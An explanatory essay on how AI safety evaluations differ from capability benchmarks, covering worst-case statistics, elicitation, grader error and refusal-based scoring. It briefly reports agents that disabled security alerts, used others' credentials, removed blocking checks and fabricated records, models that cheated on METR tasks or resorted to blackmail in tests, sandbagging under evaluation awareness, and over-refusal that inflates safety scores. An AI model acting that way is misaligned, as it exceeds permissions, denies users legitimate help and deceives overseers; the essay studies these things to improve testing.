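# Adapting Capability Evaluation to AI Safety: Worst-Case Behaviour, Baselines and Adversarial Conditions

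## What capability evaluations measure and what safety evaluations have to show

An evaluation of an AI model consists of a set of tasks and a rule for scoring what the model does. Most current evaluations test large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, with the right tools, operate a computer. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model, customers consult the results when choosing between products, and regulators have started to rely on them. Nine countries and the European Union work on common methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *Best Practice* (2026) explains the procedure step by step for outside testers.

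A capability evaluation tests what a model can do at its best. A safety evaluation is meant to support a claim about the harm a model could cause or allow. The two often use the same tasks and software, but they support different claims, so habits that work well in capability testing can make a safety test misleading.

### How an ordinary benchmark works

The most common capability evaluation is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions given to every model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares it to an in-class exam. Phan, Gatti and colleagues built a well-known benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), because leading models had passed 90 percent on MMLU, an older academic test, and its scores no longer distinguished between them.

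A benchmark starts from a construct, the property that its score is meant to reflect. Here the construct was expert-level ability on closed academic questions. Specialists wrote the questions, which cover mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. The public set contains 2,500. Each question has one known answer, either a choice from a list or a short exact reply, so that a program can check it. The organisers tested each question on the leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The remaining questions went through two rounds of human review. The organisers also kept a private set to help detect models that had merely learned the public questions.

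To run the test, an evaluator sends each question to the model, and the grader records 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. The score is the average:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

where xᵢ is the mark on question i and n is the number of questions. The evaluator then lists the models in order of score. Under this rule "I don't know" earns the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, so a guess costs nothing.

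*New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, separates two quantities that this average might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly these questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on the larger set of similar questions that the benchmark samples. The simple standard error for generalized accuracy is the standard deviation of the marks divided by √n, so a model that gets half of 2,500 questions right has a standard error of one percentage point. Two models can differ reliably on the benchmark itself even when there is only weak evidence that they differ on the larger set.

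The procedure works well for its purpose. For example, it is an inexpensive and reasonably fair way to find out which of two models is better at chemistry.

### The claim a safety evaluation has to support

A developer who publishes a benchmark score claims, roughly, that the model usually does well on questions of this kind, and one wrong answer in 2,500 lowers the score by only 0.04 percentage points. A developer who calls a model safe to release needs to show something closer to "no one covered by the threat model can use the model to cause this harm". A threat model specifies who might cause harm and with what access, skill, time and money. The safety claim covers everyone within those limits and everything they might try, so a single counterexample disproves it.

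In *NLG Evaluation*, a short history of how researchers test computer-written text, Reiter (2026) says that a representative sample is enough for performance tests because they concern the average case. Safety tests also have to cover worst-case behaviour and behaviour under attack, so the tester has to look for misbehaviour everywhere, including odd cases that are hard to predict. For example, he considers a medical model unacceptable if 99.9 percent of its output is good but the other 0.1 percent is harmful. At a million answers a day, that model would give a thousand harmful ones.

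Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses the same percentages but draws two contrasts. The first is between mainstream work, which shows what a system can do, and safety work, which has to show what it "cannot be made to do". The second is between average performance and the worst outcome. A study can get only one of these right. For example, a team might attack a model in earnest but report only its average performance across the attacks, which would hide an attack that always worked.

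A single success proves that a system has an ability, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it lacks one. Navaie accepts that the possible inputs are effectively unlimited and that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system. He uses aviation's target of fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours only as an analogy, because AI lacks the accident statistics and stable behaviour that would make such a number meaningful. He keeps the principle that evidence should be stronger when the possible harm is worse and harder to reverse. That principle is usable, but his stricter demand, that any non-zero chance of catastrophe counts as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise, is hard to reconcile with his own point about unlimited inputs. A tester can still report that a team of known skill, with known access, failed to produce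 a particular harm in a known number of hours, so a safety claim should state those limits.

Tests also need support from other kinds of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) in which Google DeepMind argued that its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme against their developers. The reviewers objected that the company relied almost entirely on behavioural tests. Traditional safety engineering would add formal analysis, operating experience, the reasoning behind the design and independent assessment.

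Navaie's pilot survey suggests that research practice needs to improve. Of ten papers on alignment (the problem of keeping a model's aims acceptable to people), four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four came from subfields that study attacks on models. None cited independent verification of its central claim. These figures are only indicative because the sample was small and had a single coder.

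### Dangerous capabilities, propensities and safeguards

Whether a high score is good news depends on what the tester counts.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as a measure of how close a model is to a threshold of ability that would enable severe harm. Testers mostly use proxy tasks, because carrying out the real ones would be unethical or too expensive. The method is much like a benchmark, except that a high score is a cause for concern, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability.

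Propensity is how readily a model behaves in a certain way when it could do otherwise, for instance how often it deceives a user. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats it as the link between an ability and the likelihood of harm. A high rate of unwanted acts is bad, but a low rate is harder to interpret, because a model that cannot complete a task will also rarely complete it harmfully.

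*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tries to distinguish safety from incapability in agents that operate a phone. It scores safety only in cases where the agent produced a relevant action. Across eight models, general skill at phone tasks correlated strongly with producing a relevant action (r = 0.906) and weakly with choosing the safe one (r = 0.239), though eight models are too few to estimate the second correlation precisely. A more informative comparison is between Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5, which scored almost the same on ordinary tasks (53.0 and 52.8 percent) but acted safely in 88.0 and 31.4 percent of the relevant cases.

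*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, handles the same problem by pairing each of its 212 risk tasks with a harmless twin. If the risk task is to merge code that a failing check ought to block, the twin has the same workflow with the check passing. The agent attempts each version four times. A risk task counts towards the agent's safety score only if the agent completed the twin all four times, so it gets no credit for avoiding harm just because it couldn't do the work.

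A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. Testers of safeguards act as attackers and report an attack success rate, the share of attempts or of harmful requests that succeed, so a higher rate means a weaker safeguard. Some testers instead report how often the model refuses, where a higher score looks better, but a model that refuses most requests may still give usable instructions on the few it answers. *FUSE* (2026) argues that refusal rates alone therefore understate risk. It also argues that measuring only hazardous knowledge overstates risk, since the model may refuse to share what it knows, and that the severity of harmful answers means little unless testers also know how often the model answers.

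### How the cost of error reverses

If a capability evaluation misses an ability that the model has, the model ranks slightly lower than it should. The developer has good reason to complain and rerun the test with better prompts, and customers will probably discover the ability anyway. If a safety evaluation misses the same ability, the people who decide on release wrongly believe that the model lacks it, and they may leave out a safeguard they would otherwise have built. Nobody has much commercial reason to correct this mistake, and the person who discovers it may be someone looking for a way to cause harm.

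The opposite error also has different consequences in safety evaluation. An overrated product disappoints its buyers, whereas a false alarm about danger delays a useful model or leads to needless restrictions on it. Further testing can usually undo this harm.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) concludes that decision-makers should treat dangerous-capability results as lower bounds and keep a conservative margin, since some unknown method might elicit more capability from the model. Developers already use a kind of margin. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they cannot run evaluations constantly, so they set a warning to trigger some months, or some amount of training compute, before the model would reach the capability threshold. However, a lower bound does not show how far the model's true capability exceeds it,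 so the size of the margin remains a matter of judgement.

### Assumptions that fail in a safety test

Benchmark scores are easy to interpret if the test items represent real use, but often they do not. Bean and colleagues (2026), whose work Reiter describes, found that language models handled medical scenarios well when they received the scenario directly or talked to a simulated patient, but did much worse with real people, who often explained themselves confusingly. The safety of an answer can also depend on who receives it. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to rate the safety of health and financial advice with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, adding the description lowered the rating of identical answers from 5 to 3 on a seven-point scale. The researchers did not formally validate the ratings against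 human judges, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size.

Averaging also assumes that errors are alike and cancel out. NIST gives the example of a reasoning benchmark where a group of models averaged about 83 percent on two different tasks. On one task, the models were fairly consistent on any single question but varied a good deal between questions; on the other, the reverse was true. This difference matters a lot for safety testing because an attacker can reuse a prompt that reliably makes a model fail. The relevant quantity is the failure probability, the chance that one sampled output for a given prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. The International Network therefore recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and, for risk, worst-case statistics, which depend on the most harmful outcomes within stated limits.

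Unlike a fixed set of exam questions, an adaptive attacker changes approach after seeing how the system responds. A model that resists a fixed list of harmful requests has therefore passed an easier test than the one it will face. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions in response to one form of request, a flaw researchers discovered only after its release.

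The tester's effort matters much more when the aim is to find the most a model can do than when it is to rank models given the same prompt. Drawing out a model's full capability is called elicitation, and it can involve prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation. Developers have a reason to work for a high benchmark score, but less reason to do so in a dangerous-capability test, where a low score clears the way to release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is meant to correct this. It requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation and match the capabilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator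 Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

Benchmark designers assume that a model tries to do well. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, violates that assumption. It becomes a concern once a model shows evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises it is being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists evaluation awareness among the tendencies that now make safety testing harder in practice. The International Network warns that a model may have this awareness without expressing it in words. Navaie suggests that a pass may itself be evidence of deception. That holds only if deceptive models pass more often than honest ones. If both pass equally often, a pass is no evidence either way.

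Finally, a ranking compares models with each other and treats any improvement over the previous model as progress. This is a poor standard for harm, because a model can refuse more often than its predecessor and still be far more useful to an attacker when it does answer. Safety testers need a baseline, which is the person, system or state of the world they compare a result with. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds over that baseline, and uplift is how much using the model improves a person's success at a task. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. CSET notes that a model's ability to supply a piece of information does not show how easily someone could find it elsewhere on the internet. It also cites Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), who studied people planning simulated biological attacks and found that the participants' own expertise affected their plans more than access to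 a language model did. The models in that study are long out of date, but testers still need a comparison group working without the model.

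## What a safety score counts, and how grading errors distort it

A safety score reflects real harm only if the tester chose the right harm to look for, wrote prompts that could bring it out and marked the outputs correctly. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as biologists do with each other's papers.

### What current safety benchmarks measure

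In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) asked the first of those questions about 210 safety benchmarks. They read each benchmark's paper and coded by hand what the benchmark tests and how its results are reported. They advise reading the counts as trends, since another coder might classify some cases differently.

| Feature of the benchmark | Number out of 210 | Share |
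|---|---|---|
| Uses a fixed, predefined set of data | 186 | 89% |
| Tests only risks that its designers defined in advance | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or wholly on pass/fail rates | 166 | 79% |
| Uses single exchanges, with no follow-up | 143 | 68% |
| Takes its definitions from an outside framework, regulation or social standard | 79 | 38% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Justifies those levels | 14 | 7% |

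Of the benchmarks that go beyond predefined risks, 33 search for new examples of known kinds of failure, and only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated.

A fixed test of a known risk is a sensible way to check that an old fault has not come back, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company using its fixed tests for this. The result is misleading when a developer presents it as evidence about safety in general. Pass/fail scoring is a bigger problem because it discards information the tester already had, counting a rude remark and a usable plan for a serious crime as one failure each.

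Severity levels improve a safety score only if their weights reflect how much worse one failure is than another. In a trial benchmark on mental-health conversations with American teenagers, Yu and colleagues used four levels and, after consulting experts, weighted them 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose one model fails ten times at the level weighted 0.1, and another fails twice at the top level. A pass/fail count makes the first model look five times worse. If the levels are instead scored 0 to 3, the first model still looks worse, with a total of 10 against 6. With the benchmark's weights, the totals are 1 and 2, so the second model looks worse. A pass/fail score also weights severity, by treating every failure as equally bad, and that choice needs as much justification as any other.

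The same caution applies to scores that look like physical measurements. Yu and colleagues point out that cutting a toxicity score from 0.48 to about half that does not mean users encounter half as much harm, because nobody has shown how the scale relates to the harm they experience. They recommend calling a benchmark result an observed frequency rather than a probability, which suggests an estimate of what will happen after release. Estimating that probability from a benchmark result requires, among other things, weighting failures by how common the requests are in real use.

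### When a safety score measures general ability

A safety score can rise because of work unrelated to safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how often this happens on safety benchmarks. The title is their term for presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its value on that combination:

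cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

where zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j, and wⱼ is the weight that the method gives to that benchmark. This single number captured about 71 percent of the variation between the models.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with safety scores arranged so that higher always meant safer, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They repeated the calculation using the amount of computation used to train each model instead of its capability score.

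Many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including two popular tests of alignment with human preferences. The correlation was 78.7 percent for MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62.1 percent for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The correlations with training computation were almost the same, at 79.8 and 61.5 percent. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 67.5 percent on average. A developer could therefore have moved up either "alignment" ranking by training a larger model.

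MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure whether people like a model's answers, and few safety researchers would rely on them as tests of serious harm. This supports the complaint about how developers use such scores.

Another objection is that ability can make a model safer. An agent that understands an instruction properly is less likely to delete the wrong file, and Ren and colleagues accept that capable systems should have fewer accidents of this kind. Their answer depends on what the benchmark is for. A customer who wants to know whether a model will delete the wrong file can still use a score that correlates highly with capability. But a funder who wants to know whether a safety team achieved anything has a very good reason to ignore that score, because it would probably have risen without the team.

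The correlation also does not show why the two scores move together. Large developers can afford both more computation and more safety training, so scores for a property that only safety training improves might still rise with capability. To separate the effect of safety training from that of capability, a researcher would have to compare versions of one model with and without safety training.

The correlations are also uncertain. With 26 models, a standard approximation gives the Chatbot Arena correlation a 95 percent interval of about 31 to 81 percent, and the true uncertainty is larger because some models are related and come from the same developer. Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40 percent as low, so the data do not firmly rule out a low correlation with Chatbot Arena. The MT-Bench correlation is more certain, with an interval of about 58 to 90 percent.

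A low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test scored at random would have a correlation near zero.

The models in the study are now old; the strongest included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B. Later work gives some reason to think that a better-designed score can avoid the problem. For example, *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* found a weak correlation between skill and safe choices, although it used a different method and so is not a replication. Still, *Safetywashing* recommends that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also publish its correlation with capability, and that recommendation does not depend on the exact figures.

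### Why refusal is a poor substitute for safety

Many benchmarks count refusals because they are easy to recognise, but the simplest way to get a perfect score is to refuse everything.

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index meant to prevent models from scoring well by refusing everything. The company, which publishes comparisons of AI models, pairs harmful requests with harmless ones from the same area. It combines the refusal rate on the harmful requests with the answer rate on the harmless ones, giving more weight to refusals. Whether this prevents the problem depends on the type of average. An ordinary weighted average with 70 percent of the weight on refusals would still give 70 points out of 100 to a model that refused everything. A harmonic mean would give that model zero, because it falls to zero when either rate is zero.

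Counting unnecessary refusals also shows whether the model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refuses 80 percent of harmful requests is telling them apart fairly well if it refuses only 2 percent of harmless ones, but not at all if it refuses 80 percent of those too.

Artificial Analysis limits the index to harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Counting refusals is reasonable for these harms because declining is nearly always the right response. The company leaves out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, so a high score is not evidence about how a model behaves in those areas.

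Refusal can be the wrong response. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, reports an example from the guidance of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A model that declines every question about suicide could do well on a refusal test while leaving a person in crisis without support. In biology and computer security also, a good answer often helps with the legitimate part of a request and withholds the operational detail. Such an answer doesn't fit a grading scheme whose only options are "refused" and "complied".

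Tests with more detailed scoring have found failures that a refusal count would miss. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, had 19 licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors write 718 dialogues and tested 25 models on them. According to UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, in about 35 percent of the dialogues the models recognised the distress but did not offer useful resources such as a crisis line. Many of those replies were empathetic, and they were neither refusals nor harmful instructions, so a benchmark with only those two categories would not have counted them as failures.

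Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* describes a similar gap, found by Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI systems. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and found that current chatbots almost never explicitly encourage suicide, but often still help when a user asks for fiction or role-play about the user's own death. A benchmark that tests only for explicit encouragement would pass nearly every current model and miss the remaining problem.

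### Single questions and longer conversations

Testing a model on whole conversations instead of single questions can change its score just as much. In an account of how it protects users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6 percent of single requests involving clear risk and refused only 0.075 percent of harmless ones. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, responded appropriately to 97.2 percent of the risky requests, so the two models looked similar by this measure.

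On longer conversations, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 86 percent of the time and Opus 4.1 56 percent. That is a gap of 30 percentage points, compared with 1.4 on the other test. The two tests used different material, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop in scores. Newer models have since replaced both, but the results still show that a test is no longer useful for comparing models when they all score close to 100 percent.

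### Questionnaire answers and an agent's actions

A questionnaire asks a model what it would do, or which action is right. An agent test gives the model tools and a job, then records what it does. Scores from both can have the same label, such as "ethical behaviour". For example, Ren and colleagues list the benchmarks ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI under machine ethics. ETHICS tests whether a model understands human moral norms in everyday situations, while MACHIAVELLI measures how often an agent seeks power or causes harm in text adventure games. A model could do well on ETHICS simply by knowing the norms.

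One of several reasons to expect a model's answers and actions to differ is that a question about ethics already identifies the ethical issue, while an agent at work has to notice it among hundreds of other details. OpenAI describes an agent whose user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. A model might correctly answer that agents should not disable security alerts without permission and still make this mistake, because the instruction didn't mention security.

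Another reason is that an improper action may be the quickest way to finish a real task. OpenAI used other AI agents to search for misbehaviour and found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking progress, and made up replacement records without telling the user. A questionnaire creates no such pressure, since the model loses nothing by choosing the proper answer.

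Ryan reports Anthropic's warning that small changes in format can also affect scores, such as making a multiple-choice question open-ended or even reordering the possible answers. A score that changes when the answers are reordered is poor evidence of what the model will do with access to a company's files.

Agent tests have a milder version of the same problem. OpenAI compared results on its tests with behaviour in real use. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use. But models that reasoned a lot about what the test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they would ignore a warning. A test like this can rank models well and still give the wrong failure rate, so a good ranking is not enough to support a claim that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand tasks.

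Doing well on one agent test is also weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations. After Anthropic reported substantial progress on tests where earlier models had resorted to blackmail, researchers writing on its Alignment Science Blog explored a wider range of simulated workplaces and found other concerning behaviour. These cases, together with the reasons above, are a good argument against inferring a model's actions from its answers. A more direct check would be to give a model each dilemma twice, once as a question and once as a task with tools, and count how often its answer matches its action.

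### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers how to design, run and report safety tests. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, including how severe the harm would be. This is narrower than the usual definition, which also includes tests of dangerous capabilities, but it makes clear that scoring should determine whether the model did the right thing given the input.

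According to recommendations reported in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, testers should start with a precise question about the behaviour they want to study. They should decide whether they are observing how a model behaves or testing whether an intervention changed its behaviour. Testing an intervention requires a comparison, for instance between two versions of the model. Measurement specialists should work with experts on the harm, such as psychologists or biologists, who can judge what a good response would be. Test material should be new and varied, because older questions may have been in the model's training data.

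For conversations, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so the exchange can develop differently each time. The tested model fails the whole conversation if it gives an inappropriate response at any point. This makes sense when one bad answer is enough to cause harm.

But failing a conversation for any bad turn makes the score depend on the conversation's length. If a model has an independent 1 percent chance of failing on each turn, it will fail 9.6 percent of ten-turn conversations and 18.2 percent of twenty-turn ones. Two developers who use this rule can therefore compare their results only if their conversations are about equally long. Grading errors also accumulate. If a program marks each turn separately and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe turns, it will fail about one in ten safe ten-turn conversations.

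Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* applies the same principles to a grant programme and suggests at least 100 distinct items for a complex test with several turns and at least 1,000 for a simpler single-turn test. It asks researchers to measure both harmful compliance and unnecessary refusal, report results by severity, and mark each aspect of a response separately. It asks them to test the product they are making a claim about, because a test through the API may not reflect the consumer chatbot, which can have different instructions and filters.

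These standards are sensible, but a developer that follows them is still grading its own work. Outsiders can check the grades only if the developer releases enough of the test and its settings for them to repeat it. The wellbeing guidance sets this expectation for researchers who apply for grants.

### How much a scoring rule can change

The same model can get very different scores depending on how evaluators treat cheating. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR published estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

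If the tester counts every cheating attempt as a failure, the result is the lowest possible estimate, which may be too low because the model might have been able to complete some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives the highest estimate, but credits the model with work it did not do. Any estimate in between depends on a guess about what would have happened without the cheating. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

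In a safety evaluation, cheating is also a finding about the model's propensity to break rules. Any scoring rule that folds cheating into a measure of ability hides that finding. A tester can avoid this by giving cheating its own category and publishing the number of attempts in each category, so that readers can see how much the headline figure depends on the scoring rule.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

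All of this assumes the grades are correct. Human experts are too slow and expensive to read every output in a large test, so testers usually have another language model do the grading. Its mistakes matter most when failures are rare, which is when a developer would want to call a model safe.

Two numbers describe a grader that sorts outputs into safe and unsafe. The detection rate, d, is the share of real failures that it flags. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of safe outputs that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is p, the observed rate of flags is:

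observed rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a model fails 0.1 percent of the time, and its grader catches 90 percent of failures and wrongly flags 1 percent of safe outputs. In 100,000 outputs, the grader will flag 90 of the 100 real failures and 999 of the 99,900 safe outputs. Those 1,089 flags give a measured failure rate of 1.09 percent, almost eleven times the true rate, and only about 8 percent of the flags are real failures.

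The same grader can also make a model look safer than it is. If the true failure rate is 50 percent, as it might be under attack, the observed rate is 45.5 percent. With these error rates, the two kinds of mistake cancel when the true rate is about 9 percent. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

Grading errors also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a second model fails 0.2 percent of the time, twice as often as the first. The measured failure rates would be 1.18 percent for the second model and 1.09 percent for the first, so a doubling of real failures would look like an increase of 8 percent. If one model's writing style raised the false-alarm rate from 1 to 1.2 percent, that would change its score more than the doubling did.

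Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

p = (observed rate − f) / (d − f)

With the figures above, this is (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1 percent. But the tester has to know f and d, and a small mistake about f ruins the answer. Each row below starts from the same observed rate of 1.089 percent and changes only the tester's beliefs about the grader.

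| Assumed detection rate | Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.100% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.113% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 0.090% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.212% |
| 90% | 1.1% | −0.012% |

An error of ten percentage points in the detection rate changes the result by about a tenth, but an error of only 0.1 percentage points in the false-alarm rate either doubles the result or gives an impossible negative value. This is because nearly all the outputs are safe, so nearly all the flags are false alarms.

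Measuring f that precisely takes a lot of human work. Experts would have to check the grader on about 38,000 safe outputs to estimate a false-alarm rate of 1 percent to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. Suppose they check 1,000 and find ten false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.5 to 1.8 percent, and the corrected failure rate from zero to about 0.66 percent. These ranges don't include the sampling error in the test itself. On a test of 1,000 single-turn items, the minimum Anthropic suggests, this model would produce one real failure on average, and the grader would add ten false alarms.

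The experts' time is better spent reading everything the grader flags. In the example, they would read 1,089 outputs and confirm 90 failures. Dividing 90 by the detection rate of 0.9 gives 100, the true number of failures, and the false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate. If the tester wrongly believed the detection rate was 80 percent, the estimate would be about 113, which is close enough for most purposes.

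The ten failures that the grader missed are among the 98,911 outputs it did not flag. That is about one in every 9,900, so a tester who read a random thousand of them would probably find none. The tester can instead estimate the grader's detection rate by running it on a separate set of known failures, but this works only to the extent that the known failures resemble the unknown ones.

### Measured errors of AI graders

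The error rates in the example are hypothetical, and published checks of AI graders rarely provide the two numbers that the correction needs. In the benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues had a language model label all the responses and compared its labels with expert judgments on 30 of them. The labels and judgments agreed exactly on 77 percent, but with so few items, the real level of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 88 percent. Most disagreements arose where the expert had inferred a meaning beyond the literal words. Errors there are worrying because indirect signs of distress were among the things the benchmark was meant to test.

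Business Standard reports a lower figure from TASTE, a benchmark Anthropic introduced in August 2026 to measure how well a model can judge proposals for AI safety research. The model tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60 percent of cases. Judging a research proposal is harder and more subjective than spotting dangerous instructions, so this figure should not be applied to ordinary safety grading.

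Overall agreement is a misleading measure of a grader when failures are rare. The grader in the worked example would agree with a perfect expert on 98.99 percent of outputs, but a program that marked every output safe would agree on 99.9 percent while detecting no failures. Testers should therefore report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, and say which outputs they used to measure each.

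Some grading errors also consistently favour certain responses or models, so they do not average out over a larger test. According to Anthropic's guidance, AI graders may overlook harmful information, prefer longer responses and favour models from the same company. For example, a grader may mark a harmful response as safe because it includes a warning. If one developer's models add warnings more often than another's, this error will bias the comparison, and using ten times as many prompts will only make the biased estimate more precise. Using a different model as the grader from the one being tested, as Anthropic advises, removes the most obvious favouritism, but models from different companies may still both treat a warning as making a response safe.

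### Why a search for the worst output finds the grader's mistakes

To find the most harmful output, testers generate many outputs, have the grader score each one, and look at the highest score. An output can get the highest score either because it is very harmful or because the grader greatly overestimated its harm.

Suppose 1,000 outputs all have a true severity of 2 on a ten-point scale, and the grader's scores scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 5.2 on average, even though no output is worse than a 2, and generating more outputs would raise it further. In practice, true severity also varies. If it varies as much as the grader's errors do, and both are normally distributed, then an output that scores four points above the average is really about two points above it.

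The yes-or-no version is just as bad. With the grader from the worked example, a search that stops at the first flagged output will stop at a false alarm about eleven times out of twelve. An automated attacker that uses the grader's score to guide its next attempt may also learn to produce text that the grader scores as dangerous but that is useless to a criminal. The tester would then report this text as a successful attack.

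Selection works in the other direction when a developer tries to improve the score. If a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, it selects partly for safety and partly for failures that this grader misses. The company could end up choosing a version that has only learned to put warnings on harmful answers. The final score would then be too low, even if the grader's error rates were accurate for the original model, because the grader catches a smaller share of the chosen version's failures.

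The remedy in both cases is to mark the selected outputs again with a grader that played no part in selecting them. Suppose a second grader has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. About 89 percent of the outputs that both graders flag are then real failures, compared with 8 percent for one grader, but the pair catches only 81 percent of all failures. Independence is a strong assumption. If the second grader makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, the share of real failures stays at 8 percent. A human expert can do the second marking for the handful of outputs at the top of the list, and the tester should report the expert's scores for them instead of the first grader's.

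## Measures of worst-case behaviour in place of the average

After scoring the outputs, an evaluator has to combine the scores into one number, and the method chosen can determine which of two models looks safer. An average estimates how often an ordinary user will see a failure. It does not measure whether someone who keeps trying will eventually cause one, or how badly the model does on the prompt it handles worst.

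### Seven statistics for the same results

Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful requests, and pᵢ is the probability that a model fails on request i. Model A never fails on 900 of the requests, fails 1 percent of the time on another 90, and fails half the time on the last ten. Model B fails 0.59 percent of the time on every request. The mean of pᵢ is 0.59 percent for both models.

Two other statistics describe repeated attempts at one task. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

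pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An attacker needs only one harmful answer, so pass@k suits a claim about attackers. A developer wants every answer to be safe, so pass^k, with safe answers counted as successes, suits a claim about reliability. V³AST-Bench applies this stricter standard when it requires a coding agent to complete a harmless task four times out of four.

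The maximum is the highest pᵢ in the test. The 95th percentile is the failure probability that 95 percent of the requests do not exceed, and the mean of the worst tail is the average pᵢ over the worst 5 percent. Finally, severity-weighted loss multiplies each failure probability by a weight sᵢ for the harm that a failure would do:

loss = (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₘsₘ) / m

where m is the number of requests. In the table below, a failure on any of model A's ten worst requests has a weight of 1 for both models, and a failure on any other request has a weight of 0.1.

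| Statistic | Model A | Model B | Claim it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.59% | 0.59% | How often failures occur in ordinary use |
| At least one failure in 10 attempts, averaged over requests | 1.9% | 5.7% | How much a persistent attacker can get |
| No failure in 10 attempts, averaged over requests | 98.1% | 94.3% | Whether the safeguard holds every time |
| Maximum | 50% | 0.59% | What an attacker who knows the weakest request can do |
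| 95th percentile | 1% | 0.59% | How most requests behave, with a stated share left out |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 10.8% | 0.59% | How bad the weak requests are as a group |
| Severity-weighted loss per answer | 0.0051 | 0.0006 | How much harm to expect in total |

Model B looks worse on repeated attempts because it can fail on every request, while model A never fails on 900 of them. Model A is much worse by the maximum, the tail mean and the severity-weighted loss. A developer worried about casual misuse across many topics could reasonably prefer A, but one worried about the ten most dangerous requests should prefer B.

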